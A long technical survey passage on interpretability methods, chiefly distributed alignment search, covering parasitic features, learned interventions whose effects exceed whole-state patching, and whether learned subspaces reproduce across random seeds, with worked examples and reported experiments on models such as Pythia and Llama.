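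- A swap between classes must change the answer. The difference along the discriminative direction is at least 2δ, where δ is the threshold for that direction. If M is the largest absolute steering coordinate of any ordinary state and s is the steering threshold, a move of M + s is always enough. λ must therefore be greater than (M + s)/2δ.
- A swap within a class must leave the answer alone. The difference is then at most the *spread*, the largest distance along the discriminative direction between two states in the same class. The move must be smaller than the *gap*, the smallest distance from an ordinary state to a steering threshold. λ must therefore be less than gap/spread.

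A suitable λ exists when

**gap/spread > (M + s)/2δ**

This is easiest to satisfy when the states in each class are close together along the discriminative direction and the classes are far apart.

The proof also needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't list. Swapping within a class doesn't change the network's answer, so the result matches the causal model only if the network's ordinary answer already does. This is true of addition but not of the invented rule, because the network ordinarily writes "is" after "the woman". In that experiment, the researchers required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender have no effect.

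### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

The researchers trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences, using the state at the last token of the subject. They measured the effect with the log odds-ratio from CausalGym. In Pythia-1B, the rotation with an added linear map had a strong effect across layers, with the greatest effect in layer 4. The plain rotation had a weaker effect.

They repeated the idea with sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts had the form "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is", and the false rule was that entertainment is positive and food is negative. Under this rule, replacing the topic of a concert prompt with that of a breakfast prompt should make "negative" more likely, even though the adjectives are all positive. On words left out of training, swaps between topics raised the probability of the target answer relative to the other answer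 by a factor of 37 on average. The imitation was imperfect, because swaps within a topic also had an effect when they should have had none under the causal model.

Nobody would propose either rule as an explanation of a real model, so neither is harmful in itself. But they show how easily the method can support a false claim, and in the case of the carry variable, researchers might believe one.

### The carry in Llama-3.1-8B

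The best rotation in MIB reached an IIA of only 65 percent for the carry in Llama's two-digit addition. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a more flexible map on 34,400 pairs. One test replaces the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, so the answer should change from 91 to 81. With this map, such swaps in layer 20 produced the expected answer at least 96.6 percent of the time.

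The new map's high score is poor evidence that Llama computes the carry and that the rotation was too simple to find it. The researchers changed the causal model so that replacing the carry should change the answer by n instead of 10. With n = 3, the answer to 27 + 64 should change from 91 to 88. The map succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time for every n from 1 to 9, as it had for n = 10, even though Llama surely doesn't compute a variable that subtracts three when there is no carry.

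The researchers then removed the learned plane from the state in layer 20. Accuracy on addition was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the untouched model and an average of 99.12 percent when they removed random planes. The drop was slightly larger than the 0.13-point variation between random planes. Llama therefore adds almost as accurately without the learned plane, even though the plane can control its answer.

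As they acknowledge, networks can compensate for removed parts, so the drop could be small even if Llama ordinarily uses the plane. The choice of layer is another limitation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama combines the two numbers in layer 18. If so, layer 20 might contain a trace of a carry that an earlier layer had already used. The experiment is strong evidence against this subspace, but Llama could still represent the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

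### Mapping the plane

A two-dimensional map also lets us see how a swap works. Sutter, Yao and colleagues took points spread evenly over the learned plane, moved a randomly chosen prompt's state to each point, and recorded how the output changed.

In the carry experiment, prompts with and without a carry form two separate clusters, but both lie in a region where the output stays the same, so moving a state from one cluster to the other doesn't change the answer. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie on either side, in the direction perpendicular to the line between the clusters. The swap works by moving the state into one of these regions. The map for gender and verb number has the same structure.

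For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular and plural subjects each lie in the region where the model produces the matching verb form, so one direction can both separate the classes and change the output.

The researchers treat the right angle as a sign that a feature is parasitic. This sign is less reliable than the position of the prompts, because a linear map can change the angle between two directions but can't move a point out of its region. Their definition also requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, a condition they describe only informally. English grammar makes it clear that gender and verb number meet this condition. But a carry does affect the tens digit, so the argument there has to rest on the map of the plane, the swaps with other values of n and the removal experiment.

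### Are pure rotations safe?

A second theorem in *Parasite Features* shows that a pure rotation can also find a parasite, under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between classes, so the threshold δ for the discriminative direction must itself be greater than M + s. The states within each class must also vary so little along both directions that their two spreads add up to less than twice the gap.

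In the example above, the rotation failed because the classes were at −1 and 1. If they were at −5 and 5, swapping along the diagonal would add 5 to both coordinates. The base (−5, −3) would become (0, 2), and the model would write "are". The published proof swaps along the difference of the two directions, which moves the output the wrong way under the paper's own definitions. The argument works if the swap is along their sum instead.

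The experiments on other models suggest that this can happen in practice. For the invented rule about gender and verb number, the highest log odds-ratio in Qwen2-1.5B was 2.83 with the added linear map and 2.03 with the rotation alone. In GPT2-medium, the rotation did slightly better, at 2.53 compared with 2.46. A value of 2.53 means the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 13. The researchers leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite in GPT2-medium. But English has no such rule for the model to learn, so it is hard to see what else could produce an effect this large.

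## Why can a learned part change the output more than the whole state?

Swapping a single DAS direction sometimes changes a model's output more than replacing the whole state that contains it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) give an example from the language model Pythia-1.4B. Their prompts were short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". They swapped a sentiment direction between positive and negative reviews and measured how far this moved the model's preference between words like "great" and "terrible". A score of 100 percent means the preference moved all the way to its value for the other review. The DAS direction scored 109.8 percent, while directions from other methods scored between 63 and 74 percent.

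The gap is larger on the CausalGym benchmark, where the median DAS score is two to three times the score for replacing the whole state. This is odd, because replacing the whole state also replaces everything along the direction DAS learns. The larger effect looks like stronger evidence that the direction carries the variable, but *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) asks whether the excess comes from the network or from the way DAS trains its direction.

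### Whole-state patching as a reference

The reference is whole-state patching at the same site, because it copies what the network computed on the source input and has no learned parameters. The output measure, z, is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. The *total effect* T is the change in z when we replace the whole base input with the source input. If z is −3 on the base and 2 on the source, T is 5.

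Whole-state patching gives exactly T when the replaced states are the only route from the input to the output, because the rest of the computation is then identical to the source run. The states at all token positions in a layer, taken together, meet this condition, and so does the *final state*, the last layer's output at the last token. Tigges and colleagues' code swaps the sentiment direction at every position of a layer, so whole-state patching there would score exactly 100 percent.

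Tanyel and Ayvaz use G for the effect of patching the whole state at a given site. G can differ from T when the site is a single position in a middle layer, because the other positions still hold values from the base input.

### When the rest pushes the output back

In the two-neuron AND network, swapping part of the state can change the output more than swapping all of it. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false). Replacing the whole state raises the score from −1.20 to −0.52, an increase of 0.68. Swapping only the coordinate for p raises it by 1.28. The whole-state swap has a smaller effect because it also changes q from true to false, which lowers the score by 0.60.

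Here the larger effect is a sign of success, since the swap has separated p from q. But a part can also exceed the whole when there is no second variable. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit change in each entry of the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz work *to first order*, which means that they treat z as a linear function of the state. A swap along a direction d moves the state by (d · Δ) d, so

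**effect of swapping along d = (w · d)(d · Δ)**

The effects of a complete set of orthogonal directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction's effect therefore exceeds this total exactly when the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number.

In their example, the source differs from the base only in the first coordinate (Δ = (1, 0)), and the output depends equally on both coordinates (w = (1, 1)).

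| What the swap replaces | Added to the base state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate along Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate along (0.92, 0.38), halfway between Δ and w | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.207 |
| Coordinate along (−0.38, 0.92), at right angles to the previous one | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect because it adds 0.35 to the second coordinate, which is the same in the base and the source. The remainder has a negative effect only because it removes this 0.35. The variable lies entirely along Δ, so the direction with the larger effect is a worse match for it. If w were (0, 1), the whole state would have no effect and the halfway direction would have an effect of 0.5, as in the dormant-pathway example.

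### The range of possible effects

A DAS direction has to work for many pairs of inputs, so we need the average effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the gradients and state changes in one matrix:

**M = average over pairs of ½(w Δᵀ + Δ wᵀ)**

The average effect of a direction d is then dᵀMd. Because M is symmetric, this takes every value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M as d varies, reaching the largest when d is the corresponding eigenvector. The effect of the whole state is the trace of M, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. For a k-dimensional subspace, the largest possible effect is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues.

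In the example, M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its trace is 1 and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207, as in the table. Researchers can compute this range from gradients before training any direction.

With a single pair, or when the gradients of all pairs point along the same line, the excess depends only on the angle θ between w and the average change in state. A direction in their plane at an angle φ from the change has an effect proportional to cos φ × cos(θ − φ). This is largest halfway between the two, at φ = θ/2, where it equals ½(1 + cos θ). The whole state's effect on the same scale is cos θ, so

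**largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)**

The effect of the best direction is 1.21 times that of the whole state at 45 degrees and 3.38 times at 80 degrees. This ratio grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees, because the effect of the whole state shrinks to zero while the best direction still has an effect.

Patching a single direction can't always change the output more than patching the whole state. Suppose that w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching any single direction has an average effect of at most 0.5, because the same direction is used for both pairs.

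### What the training loss rewards

The network and the inputs fix the range of possible effects, and the training loss determines where a learned direction falls within it. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy. If patching the whole state gives the counterfactual answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. A direction that raises the probability to 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.01, so training favours it even though the network is less certain when the whole state is patched. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives *effect-seeking*. Tigges and colleagues trained their direction to maximise the logit difference, which has no upper limit.

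A *target-aimed* objective stops rewarding larger effects once they reach a target T. One example is the squared error (effect − T)². If T is 5, an effect of 10 has a loss of 25, the same as no effect.

Difference of means, PCA and linear probes belong to neither group, since they choose a direction without running an intervention. In the example above, a swap along either Δ or w has an effect of exactly 1. Only swaps along directions between them have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, and methods that don't measure the effect of a swap do not select for those directions.

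A direction trained with cross-entropy doesn't reach the top of the range. A swap can increase z by making the source's answer more likely or the base's answer less likely, but cross-entropy falls little when an already improbable answer becomes less likely. In one set of grammatical tasks, the base's answer was always "ever", with a typical probability below 1 percent. These tasks contain almost all the cases in which DAS could have exceeded T at the final state but did not.

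Bao and colleagues proposed another objective in 2026. Their method, CDAS, keeps the DAS swap but trains the patched model to reproduce the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao and colleagues designed CDAS because they thought that steering methods that maximise a probability were prone to overfitting. CDAS matches a target distribution, so it doesn't reward ever larger effects. But the target covers the whole vocabulary, so the direction that matches it best may still give the wrong log odds between the two answers of interest.

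### Experiments at the final state

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their 90 tasks included grammar, sentiment, factual attributes and indirect object identification. They had enough data for 1,168 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they trained a single DAS direction with several losses from the same three starting points.

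In 1,124 of these cases, at least one direction had an effect significantly above T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of them, and its median effect over all cases was 2.34 times T. With a squared-error loss that had T as its target, the median distance from T was only 3 percent. With the CDAS loss, the median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T, depending on the model, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T. These runs differed only in the loss, so the loss must account for most of the excess.

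The angle also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the change in state and the gradient was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of 3.3. Angles measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect on the test pairs with a median error of 2 to 6 percent for every model except Gemma-2-9B, where the error was 28 percent. Gemma-2-9B passes its final logits through a tanh function, which makes the linear approximation less accurate.

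A second variable that pushes the output back, as q does in the AND network, could have produced the same results. In CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, for example, the source and base may differ in the noun itself as well as its number ("senators" instead of "minister"). Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.

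Overfitting to the training examples doesn't explain the excess either. DAS exceeded T on new templates for indirect object identification in all 13 models tested, and on new prompts about factual attributes in 223 of 224 cases. Testing on new inputs removes effects specific to the training examples, but not a push that is common to all inputs. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction (median effect 0.45 times T) or came from a different sentiment template (0.83 times T).

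Larger subspaces didn't remove the excess. On indirect object identification with twenty names, a single direction had an effect of only about 0.2 times T, because one direction could not work for all the pairs of names. The effect of a 16-dimensional subspace exceeded T in every model, so testing only a single direction can miss an excess. Larger models allowed a larger excess. In three model families, the largest possible effect was 24 to 41 percent higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

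### Inside the network

The researchers then compared DAS with whole-state patching throughout six models with up to a billion parameters. One prompt was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole state at the verb moved the output by 0.09T, while swapping a DAS direction there moved it by 0.86T. Across all tasks, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

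Whole-state patching at one position could understate what the network does there if the variable is spread over several words. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured how much a site adds when they also replace the state at one other part of the sentence, and used whichever combination had the larger effect on the training pairs. Even so, DAS had a significant positive effect at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching did not. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04 times T), so a small but significant effect is poor evidence that the network uses a site.

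Much of the excess comes from attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. If a is the gradient of such a score, whole-state patching changes the score by a · Δ, while a swap along d changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ), as before but with a in place of w. Swapping along a learned direction can therefore make a head attend to a word when replacing the word's entire state would not.

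To test this, the researchers repeated the swaps with all later attention weights frozen at their base-run values. At the verb in the film review, the DAS effect fell from 0.86 to 0.09 times T, the same as for the whole state. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58 percent of the excess but only 10 percent of the whole-state effect. Freezing has no effect at the final state because no attention follows it, so the excess there depends only on how the model computes the output from that state.

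Inside the network, training with squared error against T no longer stopped a learned direction from changing the output more than the whole state did. A site in a middle layer may transmit only a small part of T, but this loss is lowest when the direction produces all of it. Training with squared error against G instead kept the learned effects close to G.

CDAS has a similar problem, because it tries to match the complete source run at every site. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. DAS had a significantly greater effect than whole-state patching at 4,300 of these sites with cross-entropy, 4,354 with the squared error aimed at T, and 3,720 with CDAS.

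Even an untrained direction can change the output more than the whole state does. On tasks other than indirect object identification, swaps along the direction halfway between the mean change in state and the mean gradient had 2.11 times the total effect of whole-state patching, summed over sites. Swaps along the mean change in state alone had 0.88 times the effect, and swaps along the mean gradient alone had 0.93 times.

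### CausalGym and the sentiment direction again

In CausalGym's published results, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size. The other methods beat it in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code, which mixed up the token positions of the base and source inputs. The error affected the 19 of 29 tasks in which the two inputs can have different numbers of tokens.

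They corrected the error and reran these tasks on the five smallest models. The typical score for difference of means rose from 58–78 percent of the whole-state score to 96–98 percent, and the probes reached 96–100 percent. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state. The coding error therefore explains part of DAS's published lead over the simpler methods, and the rest exceeds anything the network transmits at those sites.

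Arora and colleagues also used DAS to trace how Pythia-1B predicts "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". They concluded that the information about negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching supports this route. But in layers 6 to 8, after the network had already passed the information on, patching the whole state at "No" moved the output by at most 0.06 times T, while swapping a DAS direction there moved it by 1.1 to 1.4 times T. Freezing attention removed at least 97 percent of the DAS effect at "No".

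The sentiment result is less certain than CausalGym's. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on Pythia-1.4B, the score was 114.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 85 to 137. The published 109.8 percent could therefore be chance variation around 100. In six other models, the scores ranged from 79 to 199 percent, and none was reliably above 100. The tests used fewer than 30 prompts per model. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective but tested it at every position, so the training loss never acted on the site where researchers measured the excess.

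Benchmarks that report IIA can miss when a learned part has a larger effect than the whole state, because IIA measures only whether the answer is right. In 317 cases at the final state, DAS and whole-state patching both got every test pair right, although DAS had a significantly larger effect on the log odds. Where whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, DAS's larger effect can give it a higher IIA. DAS had a significantly higher IIA in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded T.

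### Checking a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site, including its effect in combination with another part of the sentence, and give an interval for the result.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, don't count the excess as extra evidence about the site.
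3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The check needs no training and takes at most five patched runs per test pair. The table shows its results for the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of T.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
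|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

DAS at "sweet" in layer 8 has about the same effect as the network itself produces there. The result at "cherished" looks stronger, but nearly all of it is beyond what the network produces at that word.

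A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that a direction carries the right variable, since the whole state always has a ratio of 1 when measured alone. A ratio above 1 isn't always a fault either, since correctly swapping p in the AND network has almost twice the effect of replacing the whole state. The check is therefore most useful when the base and source differ in only one variable and the swap should produce the source's own answer. It is of little use for testing isolation on RAVEL, where replacing the whole state is bound to fail because it changes every attribute at once.

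Whole-state patching also measures only a net effect, so it can't distinguish a site that transmits nothing from one with two routes whose effects cancel, as in the dispute over dormant pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz answer that only the net effect reaches the output, but they accept that their comparison doesn't settle whether a learned effect at such a site is an illusion.

G can exceed T when the whole state is replaced at only some positions. In Pythia-410M, replacing the whole states at the adjective and verb moved the output by 120 percent of T in layer 14 and 122 percent in layer 15. The patched run mixes states from two inputs, and the later layers may respond more strongly to the mixture than to either input alone. Learned effects at such a site should be compared with G, though G may also include a response that the network never gives on ordinary inputs.

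The eigenvalue range is less reliable inside the network than at the final state. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, and freezing attention removed 85 percent of DAS's effect at those sites. The three-step check compares two measured effects, so it doesn't rely on the predicted range. But the measurements inside the network cover only single directions, and all the models were base models.

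## Would a second search find the same subspace?

DAS starts from random values, which are fixed by a number called the seed, and returns one subspace, a single point on the Grassmannian. That subspace is arbitrary if a different seed would have led to another subspace that scores just as well.

Two runs can differ in three ways. They may return different basis vectors for the same subspace, which is harmless because the swap depends only on P Pᵀ. They may share the directions that matter but differ in the remaining dimensions. Or they may return subspaces that have little in common but get similar scores.

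### Spare dimensions

Suppose that a variable occupies four dimensions of a state with 4,096 entries, and a researcher runs DAS with k = 16. A perfect search has to include those four dimensions, but almost any other twelve will do. Two such searches share four directions, so four of the cosines between their subspaces are close to 1. The remaining directions are almost unrelated. Two random 12-dimensional subspaces of the other 4,092 dimensions have cosines of about 0.1 or less, and the squares of these average 12/4,092, or 0.003. The overlap is then

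**(4 × 1 + 12 × 0.003) / 16 ≈ 0.25**

The average makes this look like a poor match, although both searches found the whole variable. The list of angles shows the four directions they share.

The loss depends little on which spare directions the search picks. To first order, swapping along a random direction has on average only 1/4,096 of the effect of swapping the whole state, so twelve of them add about 0.3 percent. Specifying a 16-dimensional subspace here takes 16 × 4,080 = 65,280 numbers, and 12 × 4,080 = 48,960 of them specify only the spare directions, so three quarters of what the search returns would depend on the seed.

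Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if the gradients of all pairs point along one line, a larger subspace can't have a larger effect than the best single direction, to first order. Fifteen dimensions of a 16-dimensional subspace would then be unnecessary. The same may be true of most of the 200 to 400 dimensions that Boundless DAS assigned to each true-or-false variable in Alpaca.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) contains a likely example. It examines how Qwen2.5-3B chooses between values that belong to different "mental spaces", a linguists' term for contexts such as a belief or a story. DAS changed the model's choice in 88 percent of cases with one dimension, 97 percent with two, and 100 percent with four, eight or sixteen. If four dimensions are enough, the other twelve in a 16-dimensional subspace are unnecessary.

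Spare dimensions can be hard to separate from necessary ones. *Beyond the Readout* ordered the directions in its arithmetic subspaces by how well they aligned with periodic patterns in the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first eleven directions recovered about 84 percent of the full effect, and the other five did little on their own. In Gemma4-12B-it, the first eleven recovered 23 percent and the other eleven 7 percent. Either half would look nearly useless if we tested it alone, but the two together recovered far more.

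A direction that is not needed for one set of prompts may matter for another, as with the larger subspaces on RAVEL, so it is safer to use the smallest k that works.

The starting procedure can make shared directions harder to distinguish from spare ones. If both runs in the first example stayed within the same 256 principal components, the cosines for the spare directions could reach about 0.4 instead of 0.1. The four shared directions would then stand out less, even though the overlap would rise only to 0.29.

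### Different subspaces with the same score

In the copying network from the dispute over dormant pathways, swapping along either of two perpendicular directions gives an IIA of 100 percent. The network's state is (x, 0, x), its output is twice the second number plus the third, and the two directions are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2.

How many solutions tie depends partly on the score. In the AND network, for example, a whole range of directions has a perfect IIA for p. A loss that aims at a fixed effect can leave even more freedom. Take a state with three coordinates, where the source differs from the base by (1, 0, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does swapping along any of these directions:

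| Direction | Coordinate difference × gradient along the direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 × 1.41 | 1 |
| (0.82, 0.41, 0.41) | 0.82 × 1.22 | 1 |
| (0.82, 0.41, −0.41) | 0.82 × 1.22 | 1 |

The last two directions include the third coordinate, which doesn't differ between the inputs and has no effect on the output. All four directions lie on a closed curve of solutions. In a state with 4,096 entries, the solutions generally form a 4,094-dimensional surface, because a unit vector has 4,095 degrees of freedom and matching the target removes one.

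Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that every direction on such a surface minimises a loss that depends only on the average effect. Their experiments used a separate target for each pair of inputs, which should rule out some of these directions. But swapping along either the mean change in state or the mean gradient can match the effect of swapping the whole state, even though these two directions are typically about 80 degrees apart (a squared cosine of 0.03).

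Cross-entropy breaks most of these ties because it rewards larger effects, and usually only one direction has the largest effect. Gradient descent may still fail to find that direction. On one sentiment task in Pythia-160M, one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's three runs was doing much worse than the other two after the first pass through the training data.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough that they could test every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They wrote two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logic gates, and looked for groups of neurons whose activations could stand for the result of each gate. They found 159 ways to assign the gates to groups of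 neurons with an IIA of 100 percent, including some for each algorithm.

They also searched in the opposite order, starting with *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits and, for each one, listed every interpretation that assigns logic gates to its neurons and fits their activations. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

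The numbers of explanations grew with the size of the network. The table gives the medians for networks with two and five neurons per hidden layer.

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments of an algorithm to neurons | 8 | 3,700 |
| Interpretations of circuits | 38 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

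Méloux and colleagues considered only whole neurons. A group of neurons in one layer is a special case of a linear subspace, so allowing directions that don't align with individual neurons could only add solutions. But their counts are a poor guide to how many subspaces would score equally well in a language model. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, which give sixteen pairs of base and source, so perfect IIA is a weak requirement. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four, so more varied behaviour seems to leave fewer possible explanations.

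They also count two explanations as incompatible if the explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of these explanations may be compatible, since a network can compute a variable in one layer and pass it on to the next. Explanations that use different algorithms are a more serious problem.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control a network, but they think current tests are too weak for understanding how it works. In their experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

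### Retraining sparse autoencoders

There is much more evidence about how random seeds affect sparse autoencoders than about how they affect DAS. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 states in the same order, changing only the starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

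About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 percent. When training was extended to ten billion tokens, about 8 percent were still unstable. But deleting the unstable features harmed the reconstruction of GPT-2's states much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

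The unstable features rarely reappeared, but the space they spanned was similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the leading directions of this space in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. They propose that each run produces a different basis for a common region of the state space.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers generated 32-dimensional states from 100 known features, 80 in general directions and 20 within one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. When twenty directions share a plane, many other sets of directions can describe the same data about equally well.

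The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because the shared subspace is large. The unstable features effectively spanned 59 to 65 percent of the state's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Two random subspaces of that size would have an overlap of about 0.6. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run. It did almost as well on other runs. They don't claim that every unstable feature arises from a choice of basis.

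A different basis is harmless for DAS, because researchers interpret the subspace as a whole, but it matters a great deal for a sparse autoencoder, where they name each feature separately.

### When the data determine the subspace

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, give conditions under which only one subspace fits. They study a simple model of a family of prediction tasks. In task t, the answer is a weighted sum of the entries of an input x, plus noise, and the weights always lie in the same r-dimensional subspace:

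**y = (Uβₜ) · x + noise**

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace, and βₜ contains the r numbers that distinguish one task from another. The inputs have mean zero and a known, invertible covariance Λ. If the noise is unrelated to the inputs, averaging x times y within a task gives ΛUβₜ. Multiplying by Λ⁻¹ leaves Uβₜ, a vector in the subspace. With enough different tasks, these vectors span the subspace and therefore determine it.

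The basis remains undetermined because we can rotate U and apply the opposite rotation to every βₜ without changing any prediction. The subspace is therefore *identifiable up to rotation*, the same harmless freedom as in DAS.

For example, suppose the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates. Two tasks with weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) determine this plane, but tasks with weights (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) determine only a line, and any plane containing that line fits them equally well. The search also requires knowing which data belong to which task. If half of the data come from weights (1, 0, 0) and half from (−1, 0, 0), the averages cancel and give no information about the subspace.

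The theorem concerns regression and doesn't guarantee that DAS has a unique solution, but DAS also needs varied training pairs. If every training pair swaps Monday and Tuesday, the data give little information about the rest of the plane in which a model arranges the days of the week. A larger k would then add dimensions that the training pairs can't determine.

Tang and colleagues also tested subspaces in Llama-3-8B by giving it prompts with corrupted examples. Restoring a subspace of about 70 dimensions from the intact prompt recovered 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy, and restoring everything outside it recovered nothing. The copying network shows why this result doesn't rule out a second working subspace at right angles to the first. If the known subspace is (0, 0, 1), replacing everything outside it changes only the first number and leaves the output the same, yet swapping along (1,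 1, 0)/√2, which lies entirely outside it, works perfectly.

### Repeated runs of DAS

Few published studies appear to measure the principal angles between DAS subspaces from different seeds. Researchers often train with several seeds, but they usually report the best or average score. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, for example, three runs with a single dimension scored between 88 and 100 percent, but we can't tell from these scores whether the runs found similar directions.

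*Beyond the Readout* comes closer to a direct comparison because it trained each of its 22-dimensional subspaces from three seeds. Subspaces for the same variable from different seeds were more similar than the subspaces for addition and subtraction, which had an overlap of 0.45. The overlap of 0.006 expected between uniformly random subspaces is too low a baseline here, since every run began among the same principal components.

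The study also took the subspace each seed found for addition in text and applied it to images. On average, the three subspaces recovered 31, 25 and 35 percent of the effect of subspaces found on the images themselves. If the seeds had found the same subspace, these figures should have agreed. Chance may explain part of the difference, since standard runs in the study used at most 128 test pairs of this kind. When the study applied the image subspaces for subtraction to text, the three seeds recovered 69, 70 and 69 percent.

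The most similar test with different data is the refitting of the refusal subspaces, where overlaps ranged from 0.33 to 0.69. Those subspaces came from principal components rather than DAS, and each had only two dimensions, which left little room for spare directions.

Anyone who reports the angles also needs a way to decide which are small enough to count as shared. In brain imaging, *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) compares each principal angle with the angles between a subspace and random vectors. A principal angle below a low percentile of the random-vector angles counts as a sign of reproducibility, and it counts as strong evidence if most of the principal angles are that small.

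A single angle below this threshold is weak evidence that two DAS runs found the same subspace. Principal angles are measured between the best-matching directions in the two subspaces, so they are smaller than the angle to a vector chosen at random. For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a state with 4,096 entries, about four of the sixteen angles would fall below a 5 percent threshold. Comparing the full list of angles with lists from pairs of random subspaces avoids this problem, but the random subspaces should come from the same starting span as the DAS runs.

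### Repeatable but wrong

If two runs that differ only in their seed find the same subspace, the result probably doesn't depend on the seed. It can still be wrong, because both runs use the same data, site and loss, so they share any bias these introduce.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions with cross-entropy. At the final state, the median cosine between these directions and the one their theory predicts was 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the model. Different seeds should therefore often give similar directions. But on tasks with two possible answers, the predicted direction is typically about 40 degrees from the mean change in state, so the loss moves every run's direction away from that change in much the same way.

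Sparse autoencoders also show that the most repeatable method does not always describe the states best. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, only 0.3 percent of an older autoencoder type's features were unstable, against 9.8 percent for the main type. But the older type explained 83 percent of the variance in GPT-2's states, while the main type explained 89 percent with about the same number of active features.

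An effect can be stable across seeds without being larger than the effect of a random direction. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* tried to change the model's choice by adding a hand-built direction to its state. The effect was between 0.42 and 0.50 for every seed, but twenty random directions of the same length had effects between 0.16 and 0.58.

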